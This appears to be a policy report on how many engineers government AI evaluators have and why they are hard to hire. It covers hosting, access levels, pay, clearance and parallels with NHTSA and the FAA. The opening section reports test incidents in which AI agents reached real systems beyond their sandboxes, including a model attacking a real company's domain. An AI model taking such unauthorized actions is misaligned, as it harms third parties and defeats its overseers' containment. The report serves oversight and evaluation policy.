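The repairs disrupted OpenAI's research as well as its testing. OpenAI immediately paused research-cluster work in which frontier models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, according to Virtualization Review's *OpenAI slows frontier AI training after Hugging Face breach, adds new safeguards* (2026). It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold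 over cyber risks* describes stronger isolation for untrusted code and the removal of potentially vulnerable shared services. Many projects still had to wait for OpenAI to move them to upgraded environments.

Anthropic disclosed three incidents at the end of July. It blamed a misconfiguration in a test environment run by another organisation, Reuters reported. The fictional target in one test had the same domain name as a real business, which Claude Opus 4.7 then attacked, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic has resumed the tests in which its models attacked real companies*. Evaluators can avoid such clashes by using domain endings that nobody can register, such as ".example". But a model may recognise these as artificial, so a realistic test needs ordinary-looking names that lead only to machines inside the test environment.

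On 31 August, about a month after it disclosed the incidents, Anthropic said it had resumed external cyber tests. It had also paused some reinforcement learning. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that some high-risk training environments were still waiting for manual review or better monitoring tools.

Irregular, the security company that worked with AISI on token budgets, also reviewed the incidents in its own tests. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes most of the problems to internet access controls. In most cases, models mistook the real world for a simulation. Irregular argues that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access because real attackers use it. That is a good reason to allow filtered access, but it does not justify the unrestricted access that AISI had allowed.

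More engineers would not necessarily have prevented these incidents. AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic's outside tester all let agents reach systems that should have been off limits, even though the developers had far more engineers than any government. More staff may help an evaluator recover faster. Anthropic described its pause in external tests as "several weeks", while AISI's lasted about nine weeks, but the comparison is rough because the faults and the paused work were different.

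Evaluators and developers also need to agree on what to do when something goes wrong. OpenAI learned of AISI's incident on 3 August, six days after the alert. OpenAI now plans to set clearer rules with outside testers for monitoring, stopping a test and reporting incidents. NIST has published recommended practices for responding to incidents during training and evaluation.

### Hosting an open-weight model

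Anyone can download an open-weight model, so theft of its weights is not a concern. Evaluators can still benefit from running the model on their own computers, because this keeps their tests private. If they used a Chinese developer's online service instead, they would have to send their private hacking tasks to the company. Hosting the model also lets evaluators train it further, remove its safeguards, and keep the same version for later comparisons.

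The largest models need a lot of specialised hardware. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and each takes up one byte. The parameters alone need about 1,000 gigabytes of memory, which requires at least 11 AI chips with 96 gigabytes each. The model also needs memory for every conversation in progress, so the evaluator might use 16 chips, spread over several machines. Running them for two weeks would use about 5,400 GPU hours (one GPU hour is one chip running for an hour).

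Few evaluators could build a system like this quickly, but some can share one. University of Bristol's *How we built the UK's sovereign AI supercomputing stack* describes how the university built Isambard-AI, one of the world's most powerful AI supercomputers. The university had no data centre or operations team when work began in late 2023, but the machine was running less than two years later. First-time users can apply for up to 10,000 GPU hours, enough for the two-week example above, and some national science projects can get up to a million.

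AISI's use of Isambard-AI is poorly documented. AI Tech Connect, an unsigned web page, reports that AISI runs tests there and previously used its own small cluster alongside developers' interfaces. This is weak evidence, and the university's account does not mention AISI.

An evaluator that uses a shared supercomputer does not need to employ people to run the data centre, but its engineers still have to run the model. Serving software such as vLLM loads the model's parameters, accepts requests from many agents at once and shares the chips' memory between them. It also converts messages into the exact format the model learned in training, and the model's output into tool calls that the harness can carry out. Engineers have to choose the right settings for each new model, and sometimes have to wait for vLLM to support it.

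Long agent runs also don't suit the way supercomputers normally schedule work. Isambard-AI uses Slurm, which queues jobs and runs them when machines become free. Many supercomputers stop jobs after a fixed time, often a day. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took more than 42 hours. Under a one-day limit, an open-weight model working at that pace would lose its server partway through unless engineers could move the run to a new job. Isambard-AI also has Kubernetes, which is better suited to services that must stay available.

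An evaluator needs to control who can use the hosted model and read its logs. Bristol's engineers wrote two programs for managing access: Conch, which issues the digital certificates users log in with, and Clifton, which manages their connections. An evaluator still has to decide which staff may use a model with its safeguards removed, and keep agents' sandboxes separate from the machines that run the model. Bristol expects to add ready-made model hosting and "trusted research environments", which are secure workspaces for sensitive data. Until then, users who need these presumably have to do more of the setup themselves.

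Finally, someone has to check that the hosted copy performs as its developer intended. Engineers sometimes store the parameters less precisely so that the model fits on fewer chips, which can make its answers worse. A wrong message format or a low limit on conversation length can also make them worse. The usual check is to run a public benchmark and compare the score with the one the developer published.

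That comparison needs enough questions to distinguish a fault from chance. Suppose the developer reports 80% and the evaluator's copy scores 75%. With 100 questions, the standard error is about 4 points, so the difference could easily be chance. With 1,000 questions, it is about 1.3 points, so the engineer should look for a fault. Question-and-answer benchmarks also miss errors in tool calls, so the evaluator should include some agent tasks.

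These checks matter when evaluators compare open-weight models with closed ones, because faults in hosting usually lower scores and would make the open-weight models look further behind than they are. A joint preliminary assessment published by UK AISI and CAISI in July 2026 found that Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, trailed the leading closed American models in hacking. AISI also estimated that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them.

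Some faults in serving software look like a weakness in the model. In the scaffold tests by Li and colleagues, Kimi K3 repeatedly sent an edit command without the text to insert. The model may have left the text out, or the serving software may have lost it when converting the output into a tool call. An engineer can tell which happened by reading the model's raw output. Two institutes can also host a model separately and compare results, though this won't reveal a fault in software that both of them use.

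### Where a closed model can run

When an evaluator tests a closed model, the developer wants to keep its weights and methods private, and the evaluator wants the same for its test tasks, because a developer that has seen them could train a model to do well on them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this the problem of mutual privacy and argue that current methods of access don't solve it.

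The British defence think tank RUSI sets out the security risks in more detail in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), which distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, the evaluator sends prompts and sees only the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, such as the scores it gives to possible next words. White-box access includes the weights, design, training data and development documents. The framework, which Google funded, deals with companies and independent researchers rather than government evaluators, but most of the technical risks are the same.

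The level of access partly determines where the model can run. In the simplest arrangement, the developer keeps the model on its own servers and the evaluator uses it through an interface. This usually provides black-box access, though the developer can also turn off safeguards or provide extra information. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes how UK AISI and CAISI worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to test safeguards in 2025, when the developers gave them "deep system access".

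The weights are fairly safe in this arrangement, but an intruder who steals the evaluator's login could use an unreleased model. Hurel and colleagues also list "access persistence", or access that continues after it should have ended, among their seven categories of risk. A security engineer can reduce both risks with short-lived logins. The private tasks are harder to protect because every prompt passes through the developer's servers, so the evaluator has to rely on the developer's promise not to keep or study the tasks.

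Alternatively, the evaluator's staff can work at the developer's premises, on computers the developer controls. They can then study the model's internal workings without the weights leaving the building. But they may have to adapt their test harness to unfamiliar systems in a few days, without the colleagues who normally maintain it. They also depend on the developer's engineers for help and have to put their private tasks on those computers.

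An evaluator has the most independence when it runs the model on its own servers, because it can keep its tasks secret and repeat tests whenever it likes. But it also takes on the risk of theft, and a stolen copy of the weights can't be recalled. It needs the same staff as it would to host an open-weight model, plus a much stronger security team. Keeping one person on duty around the clock means covering 168 hours a week, which takes about five full-time staff once holidays are included. The developer may also have to hand over its serving software, which its engineers probably designed for different hardware.

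| Where the closed model runs | What the evaluator can test | Staff the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's servers, through an interface | Answers and agent tasks, without safeguards if the developer agrees | Harness and sandbox engineers, and a security engineer to manage logins and contain agents |
| Developer's premises | The same, plus internal workings if the developer allows it | Researchers who understand model internals, and engineers who can adapt the harness on site |
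| Evaluator's own servers | Everything possible with the files the developer supplies | All of the above, plus hosting engineers and a round-the-clock security team |

Evaluators can run most tests of dangerous capabilities through the developer's interface, which requires the fewest additional staff. They can then focus their limited security effort on containment, which failed in the July test. Research on a model's internal workings is a better reason to seek white-box access, and if evaluators do that work on the developer's premises, they don't have to guard the weights themselves.

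Hardware may eventually offer another solution. Some chips can create a secure enclave, a protected area whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. In principle, a developer could load its model into an enclave and an evaluator could load its tasks, and neither would see the other's secrets. According to NIST, CAISI has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy-preserving software. But an enclave doesn't confine an agent, so an evaluator would still need engineers to build the sandbox, and others to confirm that the model inside was the one the developer had promised.

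## How many engineers do the public evaluators have, and why are they hard to hire?

UK AISI reports more than 100 technical staff, including research scientists, which is the closest any state evaluator has come to publishing a count of its engineers. Other evaluators have published less. The table gives recent figures for four of them.

| Evaluator | All staff | Technical staff | Budget | Engineering vacancies |
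|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | About 250 (August 2025) | About 90 (August 2025), more than 100 (June 2026) | £66 million a year | Two, plus one open to engineers or scientists (October 2026) |
| CAISI | Not published | Not published | $10 million a year | None (September 2026) |
| EU AI Office | More than 140 (mid-2026) | Not published, but most of the AI safety unit's 36 to 40 or so people | €46.5 million (period unclear) | Part of about 40 posts planned for 2027 |
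| Australian AI Safety Institute | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

### Staff and budgets

AISI reports funding of £66 million per financial year and has priority access to the government's supercomputers. The total of about 250 staff comes from Transformer's autumn 2025 article *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

AISI's hundred technical staff are a lot for a government body, but they cover at least eight subjects, including hacking, chemical and biological weapons, safeguards, and AI's influence on people. An even split would give each subject about a dozen technical staff, before assigning anyone to maintain the shared platform. If half of them were engineers, each subject would have about six. By the estimate above, four to seven engineers would have needed a month to test the four models that Inspect began to support in October 2026, even if they used only existing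 hacking challenges. So even the largest state evaluator probably has few engineers to spare when several models come out at once.

CAISI's budget gives a rough idea of how many staff it has. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, puts the full cost of a technical employee there at about $350,000 a year, which covers a salary of $195,200 and a share of running costs. At that rate, $10 million would pay for about 29 people if CAISI bought nothing else, or about 22 if it also spent money on overheads, contracts and computing in the proportions IFP suggests. The real number could be higher, because junior staff cost less and other agencies can lend people.

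The $10 million figure comes from ABC News, which reported in November 2026 that CAISI's budget was about an eighth of its British counterpart's. IFP's figure for the 2026 fiscal year is $15 million because it includes half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. That fiscal year ended on 30 September, so the loan money has presumably run out. The White House had asked Congress for $27 million for 2027.

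The figures for the EU AI Office's safety unit conflict slightly. In mid-2026, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff. Over 40 were in the safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. But Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit had 36 people in late July. A few people may have left, or the two counts may treat temporary staff differently. The safety and compliance units, which together enforce the AI Act, had a combined 71 people at the start of August, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

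"Most" of 36 people could mean as few as 19, and someone with a background in cybersecurity may not have built a test harness. The Office could therefore have anywhere from a handful of engineers to about thirty.

The Office has also grown more slowly than it planned. In autumn 2025 it had more than 125 staff and intended to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, for a total of about 160. That November it was planning to hire 53 more, according to *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025). By mid-2026 it had reported only "more than 140". Unless these round numbers are far from the actual headcounts, the Office either left many posts unfilled or lost people nearly as fast as it recruited them.

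Staff figures for the institutes in Canada, Japan and Singapore are hard to find. In January 2026, Australia's AI Safety Institute advertised for a risk specialist, not an engineer, to advise other parts of government. Australia had already taken part in the International Network's tests of agents, so a small institute can contribute to such tests even if it publishes little about its staff.

### How many staff do they need?

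IFP estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year to carry out its part of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, though this figure is "at least" in IFP's summary and "up to" in its appendix. IFP grouped CAISI's tasks into four kinds of work, estimated the staff needed for each, and budgeted $350,000 per person across all four. It also consulted people at leading evaluation organisations and compared its numbers with staffing at bodies such as UK AISI.

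| Item | Annual cost |
|---|---|
| Bring AI experts into government | $3.5 million |
| Develop evaluations and standards | $24.6 million |
| Run evaluations and monitor AI progress | $13.7 million |
| Share findings, work on international standards and coordinate with industry | $10.2 million |
| Subtotal | $52 million |

$52 million would pay for about 150 people at $350,000 each. IFP then adds one support worker for every six to ten technical staff, and 10% for other overheads. To that sum it adds 10% for contracts and 8% for computing. This brings the total to roughly $74 million to $79 million, so IFP's full calculation must include other costs or larger teams.

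IFP also estimated that a smaller version of CAISI would cost $26 million a year. That would cover the main tests of new American and foreign models for critical risks, such as hacking and biological weapons, but leave little for work with industry or other countries. The White House's request for $27 million would pay for roughly this smaller version.

The estimate depends heavily on how long a test remains usable. IFP assumes that evaluations can run for many years before they need major updates, so CAISI could employ more engineers at first and later move them to other work. UK AISI's experience with Inspect suggests otherwise, since its engineers release fixes and new features every few days, and harder tests have to replace those that models can already solve. IFP also prices every employee at the top of the standard federal pay scale, which overstates the cost of administrators and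 understates the cost of the most senior researchers.

IFP calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on testing if it devoted the same share of its government budget to it as the United Kingdom does. That figure is a weak guide to what CAISI needs, because testing a model costs about the same in a large country as in a small one.

The think tank Pour Demain has called for the EU to have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, reports that Pour Demain compared the AI Office's projected staff and budget with the enforcement work ahead and found them inadequate, but doesn't explain how Pour Demain arrived at 160. In September 2026, eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission for the same number in an open letter, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má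 36 úředníků* (2026).

The target's difficulty depends on which staff it counts. If it counts only the evaluation unit, which has 36 people, the unit would have to grow about 45% a year to reach 160 in four years. If it counts both enforcement units, which have 71 people combined, the required growth is about 23% a year. If the Commission fills all 40 posts it plans for 2027 and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 111 people.

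An earlier opinion piece, published in European Business Review in December 2024, called for more than 200 people in the two units by the end of 2025. It compared the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which Virkkunen had promised 200 staff to enforce. The comparison is a fair argument about political priorities, but it doesn't measure how much work it takes to test a model, and much of the work under the Digital Services Act is quite different. Neither the 160 figure nor the 200 figure separates engineers from lawyers.

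### Pay in government and at AI companies

The best-documented salaries for government evaluation engineers are in UK AISI's June 2026 advertisement for software engineers in Core Technology, the group that maintains Inspect. AISI told applicants that most offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000. The advertisement covered every level from junior to very senior, so few people will start near the top. The pay consists of a base salary and a technical allowance. AISI also contributes 28.97% of the base salary to a pension, which is about £23,000 a year on a base salary of £80,000.

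In the same month, The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI and data science, advertised a similar job in London with much lower pay. The offensive security engineer would work closely with the government to build evaluation harnesses and realistic networks for testing AI-assisted attacks.

| Employer and post | Annual pay | In dollars |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, software engineer (June 2026) | £65,000–£145,000 | $88,000–$196,000 |
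| Alan Turing Institute, offensive security engineer (June 2026) | £45,505–£51,465 | $61,000–$69,000 |
| EU AI Office, various posts (autumn 2025) | – | $55,000–$120,000 |
| CAISI, technical staff (IFP's assumption) | – | $195,000 |
| Leading AI companies, some technical staff (autumn 2025) | – | $1 million or more |

The table converts pounds at $1.35, the rate Transformer used. EU staff pay little tax, so their take-home pay compares better than the table suggests. IFP's figure for CAISI is the top salary in the highest ordinary federal grade in Washington, and CAISI may pay many people less.

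According to Transformer, technical workers at the top AI companies can easily get seven-figure pay packages, and a few get hundreds of millions of dollars. A package of $1 million is about five times the top of AISI's pay range and eight times the top of the EU's. This is a poor comparison for most engineering jobs at the evaluators, because the largest packages go to people with very scarce skills and often include shares that may lose value. Someone who maintains sandboxes may also have offers from ordinary software companies, which usually pay less than the leading AI developers.

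AISI's pay should be compared with that of an engineer who builds test harnesses or secures research platforms at a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI. If that job paid $400,000, which is a guess, it would pay twice the most that AISI normally offers. A government probably couldn't match that for a whole team without paying its engineers more than the officials who run the department. Dunton (2026) reported in *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG* that the British government offered up to £174,000 for a director general responsible for AI and emerging technology. AISI's best-paid new engineers already earn about five-sixths of that maximum.

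Some people will accept lower pay for the work itself. AISI offers engineers access to unreleased models, contact with senior officials, and freedom from the pressure to ship products. It has recruited senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, though a few prominent hires don't show that it can fill ordinary engineering posts as easily.

Pay scales seem to cause more difficulty in Brussels. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that rigid scales make it hard to attract people from companies. The Commission has some choice of contract. In May 2025, it advertised temporary information technology posts at the AI Office, with grades from AD5, the usual entry level for graduates, to AD12 (European Commission, 2025). It can therefore appoint experienced people well above entry level, but only within the published scale.

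### Citizenship, languages and security clearance

CAISI employs only US citizens, and NIST expects staff to work in person in Washington or San Francisco, with some exceptions. The San Francisco office should help with recruitment because many AI engineers live in the area, but CAISI must compete directly for them there with the companies it tests.

The EU AI Office can hire citizens of any EU country but not most British engineers, even though London has one of Europe's largest concentrations of AI talent. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, told Transformer that there are very few European AI specialists and that many of them move to the United States or work in cities such as London and Paris. To join the office, they would have to move to Brussels for a job that pays less.

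Candidates for the contract posts planned for 2027 also need thorough knowledge of one official EU language and satisfactory knowledge of another, according to the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026). This would rule out an Irish engineer who speaks only English.

Pressure to balance nationalities has slowed hiring further, according to Transformer. Baneth doubted that any formal rule required this and thought an unstated political wish for diversity was more likely. But a footnote to the European Commission's *Legal Officer* (2026), another AI Office vacancy, refers to a list of underrepresented member states. If four of a team's eight good candidates come from one well-represented country, managers may have to spend longer looking for others.

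UK AISI is much more flexible and can employ people of nearly all nationalities for many technical roles. It can therefore recruit from companies and universities in London without excluding their foreign staff, and it can hire people from the EU whom the AI Office also wants.

Security clearance can narrow the pool of candidates even in the UK. The Alan Turing Institute requires its offensive security engineer to be eligible for Developed Vetting, a high level of British clearance. Applicants must state their nationality at birth and whether they have lived in the UK for the past ten years. Many of the institute's defence posts require five to ten years of continuous residence in the UK or another NATO country. An engineer who moved from India three years ago to work for a London AI company would probably not qualify.

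Security clearance makes more sense for some evaluation jobs than for others. Someone who helps design a biological weapons test may need classified information, while someone who repairs Inspect, which is public software, may not. An evaluator can therefore consider more candidates if it separates sensitive work from general engineering. In a small team, though, this makes absences harder to cover, because an engineer without clearance can't take over a classified test when a colleague falls ill.

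Political disputes may also deter some candidates. In April 2026, while Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon, the Trump administration dropped its plan to put Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, in charge of CAISI, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). There is no direct evidence that CAISI has rejected ordinary engineers for having worked at Anthropic, but people at Anthropic could reasonably worry about it. If CAISI did exclude them, it would lose access to some of the engineers with the most relevant experience.

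### Short contracts and slow recruitment

The EU's new posts start with a one-year contract, which the Commission can extend to a maximum of six years. The Turing Institute's post lasts two years. An engineer with a permanent job, a mortgage and a family may turn down these terms even if the pay is acceptable. A fixed term can suit someone who wants a year or two in government before returning to a company, but evaluators also need people who stay and remember why a particular sandbox blocks a certain connection, or which local repair the next upgrade will erase.

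The six-year limit also forces turnover. Once a team of contract staff has reached a steady size, with people joining at different times, about one in six has to leave each year even if everyone wants to stay. Some may move to other kinds of EU contract, but only after another selection process.

Applying takes patience. For the 2027 posts, a candidate goes through these steps:

1. Register in the database of EPSO, the EU's recruitment office.
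2. Send the AI Office a separate form, by 8 September 2026.
3. Wait for a post to become available, when officials search the forms for the best matches.
4. Pass EPSO's multiple-choice tests, if not already done.
5. Attend an interview.

Passing the tests doesn't guarantee a job. Since the Commission expects the posts to open during 2027, someone who applied just before the deadline could wait four to fifteen months. An AI company could make several offers in that time. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce the dangers of AI, told Transformer that some candidates had taken other jobs while they waited for the Office. Uuk's organisation wants the Office to have more staff, but Baneth also described the search for suitable people as slow.

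Senior appointments have taken even longer. Applications to be the Office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the post was still empty in autumn 2025. By the start of August 2026, the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as chief scientific adviser, apparently the same role.

Slow recruitment matters most when people leave often. The average share of posts standing empty is roughly

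*v* ≈ *q* × *t*

where *q* is the share of staff who leave each year and *t* is the time in years that it takes to replace each of them. Take a unit with 40 posts that loses one in six of its staff each year. If each replacement takes nine months, about five posts will be empty at any time. If it takes three months, fewer than two will be. A faster process would therefore give the unit three more people without any increase in the number of posts.

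New engineers also need time to learn an unfamiliar harness. If that takes three months, the evaluator loses another three months of useful work with each departure, no matter how quickly it finds a replacement.

### Have the UK's exemptions worked?

The British government set out to free AISI from many of the usual civil service rules. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, compared it to "great startups within government". The main exemption is from the common pay framework for digital jobs, which covers most technical specialists in the civil service. AISI's software engineers are outside it because their work requires deep expertise in AI. The technical allowance lets AISI raise an engineer's pay without raising the base salary that determines pension contributions.

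AISI grew quickly under these arrangements, reaching about 250 staff less than two years after its founding in November 2023. The EU AI Office, which the Commission created two months after AISI was founded, had about half as many in autumn 2025. At least two people had moved from the Office to AISI that year, although Friederike Grosse-Holz had moved from AISI to the Office's safety unit.

It is hard to tell how much of this growth is due to the exemptions. AISI also started with £100 million, compared with €46.5 million for the EU AI Office. London has more AI specialists than Brussels, and AISI can spend more of its budget on researchers and engineers because, unlike the Office, it doesn't need lawyers and case handlers to enforce a law.

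Comparing AISI with the Turing Institute would remove some of these differences, because both seek engineers with similar skills in London. The Turing Institute has lower pay and stricter clearance rules, so if its posts stay empty for much longer than AISI's, the exemptions are probably helping. Neither employer has published how long its engineering posts take to fill or how many candidates decline an offer.

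The American case suggests that exemptions from pay limits help little without money. IFP notes that NIST can already use special authorities to pay senior specialists above the normal limit. But CAISI's entire budget of $10 million a year would cover 29 engineers at IFP's standard rate, and fewer at higher salaries. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* warns that even British levels of funding might not give CAISI enough authority, because its responsibilities are not set out in law.

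### How many people leave?

The published figures don't include an annual turnover rate for any state evaluator's engineers, which is the number most relevant to its engineering capacity. An evaluator that hires 30 people in a year and loses 25 has grown by only five, and its remaining staff will have spent much of that year training newcomers.

CAISI lost two directors in 2026. The administration hired one in April and dismissed that person within days, ABC News reported. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has since run the center as acting director. ABC News also mentions other departures from CAISI, but does not say how many people left or whether any were engineers.

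UK AISI's director moved to a more senior post in AISI's parent department in August 2025, and AISI still had an interim director in June 2026. The government kept the former director's expertise, whereas it loses an engineer's expertise when the engineer leaves for a developer whose models AISI tests.

Changes at the top can slow recruitment. Candidates for a job at CAISI in the autumn of 2026 would not have known who would be running it when they started, or whether the next director would keep their project. Such changes don't necessarily lead current engineers to leave, and engineers can also leave under a stable director.

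### What job advertisements can and cannot show

In October 2026, the AI Security Institute's job board listed eight openings. Four were "expressions of interest", which invite people to send their details without promising a particular job. The other four were for an engineering lead on the Human Influence team, a senior software engineer on the chemical and biological team, a research engineer or research scientist on a team that tests models' alignment, and someone to lead work on the risks of agents.

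AISI, which has more than 100 technical staff, may want more engineers than its two or three engineering vacancies suggest, because one advertisement can lead to several hires. Its June notice for Core Technology, for example, asked for "Software Engineers" at every level of experience. By October, AISI had replaced that notice on the job board with an expression of interest for the same group, perhaps because it had filled the posts or run out of money for more.

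Counting expressions of interest as vacancies can also overstate how many people an evaluator needs now. The AI Security Institute, for example, has invited expressions of interest from people who would work on ways to control and investigate agents, for systems that are more than a year away.

CAISI's careers page is even harder to interpret. When NIST updated it on 30 September 2026, it listed all six teams as closed to new applicants, including the one that builds infrastructure for large-scale tests. The only route left was a small one into the Applied Systems team, through a national research associateship programme that takes applications in February and August. The update introduced the center's new name, so the hiring notices may be older than the update.

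CAISI's teams could be full, the government could have frozen recruitment, or the center could lack the money to hire. The small budget, the end of the federal loan and the reported departures make a freeze or a lack of money more likely than full teams, but they don't show which it is. A freeze would keep out new engineers even if Congress approved more money.

The EU's large call for candidates doesn't yet offer anyone a job. The Commission has made the posts conditional on its 2027 budget and reserves the right to postpone or cancel them. It also hasn't said how it will divide them between technology specialists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals. If half went to technology specialists, that would be 20 people. The Commission lists ten kinds of technology specialist, from software engineers to social scientists and forecasters, so perhaps only five or ten of the 20 would build or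 maintain tests.

The two enforcement units also need staff who are not engineers, so the total number of open posts is a poor guide to how many are for engineers. In the summer of 2026, the AI Office's vacancies included a post for a legal officer, and the European Commission's *Administrative Assistant* (2026) advertised one for an assistant in the compliance unit.

Some details in job advertisements, such as the pay, who is eligible and what the engineer would do, are more reliable than the number of advertisements. If an evaluator advertises the same funded post month after month with higher pay or looser requirements, it is probably struggling to fill it. Recruitment probably worked if the advertisement disappears after two weeks and a new engineer's name appears on a research paper.

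To measure a shortage directly, an evaluator would have to publish how many engineering posts it can fund, how many it has filled, and how long the rest have been empty. The number of rejected offers, and the reasons for them, would help distinguish low pay from slow procedures. The first real test for the EU AI Office will come during 2027. If the budget is approved and many of the technology posts are still empty at the end of that year, the Commission will no longer be able to blame a lack of funding.

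## What happened when other technical regulators lacked engineers?

The oldest government AI evaluator is only three years old, too young to show what a lasting shortage of engineers would do. Technical regulators in other sectors have longer histories, and auditors have examined several of them closely. Their reports are useful for working out how a shortage does harm and which remedies have helped, but they are a poor guide to how often it does harm, because the audits usually followed a disaster or scandal.

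Regulators that lack staff often have other problems, such as weak legal powers, companies that withhold information, or pressure from industry. The main difficulty in each case below is judging whether more engineers alone would have changed the outcome.

### NHTSA and Toyota's electronic throttle

In August 2009, a Lexus made by Toyota accelerated out of control in California and crashed into a ravine, killing a highway patrol officer and three family members. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that investigates vehicle defects, received 713 complaints about unintended acceleration in Toyota's cars that year, up from 255.

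One possible cause was the electronic throttle. In older cars, a cable connects the accelerator pedal to the throttle, which lets air into the engine. In an electronic system, sensors in the pedal send a signal to a computer, which opens the throttle. A software fault or electromagnetic interference could in principle open it without any input from the driver. To rule this out, someone had to examine the control software and test the circuits.

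The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had two electrical engineers, according to the Congressional Research Service (2010). *Process Improvements Are Needed for Identifying and Addressing Vehicle Safety Defects* (2011), an audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, reported that NHTSA's defects office had 53 people, 23 of them in its investigation divisions. The office received about 40,000 complaints a year. It had no laboratory of its own and relied on about five people at NHTSA's research centre, whom managers could move to other work.

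In 2010, at Congress's request, NHTSA brought in NASA engineers with experience in computer-controlled systems, interference and software. Their study took ten months, and the Department of Transportation announced that they had found no electronic flaw that could open the throttle far enough to cause dangerous high-speed acceleration. They identified two hypothetical ways the car could accelerate without detecting a fault: a particular pair of failures in the pedal sensors, and a software malfunction in the main processor.

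NHTSA's own investigators had already blamed floor mats and sticking pedals, and NASA's results generally supported them. The shortage of electrical engineers doesn't seem to have led NHTSA to the wrong answer about the throttle, but it did leave the agency unable to settle the matter convincingly by itself. Even after NASA's study, Senator Grassley questioned whether NHTSA had found the cause, according to the trade magazine Automotive Fleet. He pointed to "tin whiskers", tiny conductive crystals that NASA had found in a Toyota pedal assembly.

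The inspector general also criticised the defects office for leaving individual investigators to decide when to seek help. Of 24 investigations into unintended acceleration across the industry, three used outside experts and six used the research centre. The other files didn't show whether anyone had considered either. More than half of the 42 investigations the auditors sampled missed the office's deadlines. NHTSA blamed the complexity of the cases, while the auditors thought the lack of a procedure for overdue cases might also have contributed. It is unclear how much a larger staff would have sped up the investigations.

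A small staff with poor records can also lose information when one person leaves. A division chief kept crash data from an insurance company outside the office's main database, and the data disappeared when the chief died.

Borrowing NASA's engineers helped NHTSA answer the question about Toyota but did much less for its next investigation. NHTSA said it would improve its knowledge of vehicle electronics and hire more people as funding allowed. In 2011, the auditors had told it to assess how many staff it needed and with what skills, but it still hadn't finished when the DOT Office of Inspector General later testified to the Senate. Another audit followed in June 2015, after General Motors recalled cars with faulty ignition switches. Work Truck's *DOT Audit Criticizes Federal Safety Investigations* (2015) lists the audit's criticisms, including poor data analysis, too few staff, weak training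 and the way NHTSA used its legal powers.

More engineers would not have solved all of this. Toyota forfeited $1.2 billion for intentionally concealing information about defects from NHTSA, and engineers can't analyse information that a company hides from them. The Congressional Research Service noted that most recalls were voluntary, partly because forcing one took a long legal process. Industry pressure, however, is a weak explanation in this case, because the inspector general looked for undue influence on the defects office's staff and found none.

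### The FAA and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft designs in the United States, but it delegates much of the checking. Its Organization Designation Authorization programme lets a manufacturer's employees approve parts of a design on the government's behalf. Boeing's engineers did most of the work of proving that the 737 MAX met the safety rules, according to The Columbian. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 47 employees, according to inspector general findings reported by World of Aviation.

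The Boeing 737 MAX had new software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically. Boeing made MCAS considerably more powerful during development. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, it repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor, and the pilots lost control. The crashes killed 346 people.

The inspector general found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues* adds that the FAA and Boeing had nevertheless followed the established certification process. According to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021), the FAA lacked the expertise and staff to supervise the Boeing employees who acted on its behalf. AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021)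 reports that Boeing had also failed to submit certification documents on its changes to MCAS.

More FAA engineers would not necessarily have caught the problem. If they could check one in twenty of the approvals that Boeing's employees made, and chose at random, they would have a 5% chance of checking any particular one. Doubling the staff would raise that to only 10%. Choosing the riskiest items would have worked much better, but the engineers needed to know which parts of the design had changed. The FAA still had not adopted a risk-based approach to supervising delegated work by February 2021, nearly two years after the second crash.

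More engineers might still have helped indirectly. Someone with time to follow MCAS through its development could have asked Boeing for the missing documents. AIN reports that engineers in the oversight office struggled to do their own certification work while supervising Boeing's. Delegation left the FAA with fewer approvals to make itself, but supervising Boeing required people who understood the aircraft almost as well as Boeing did.

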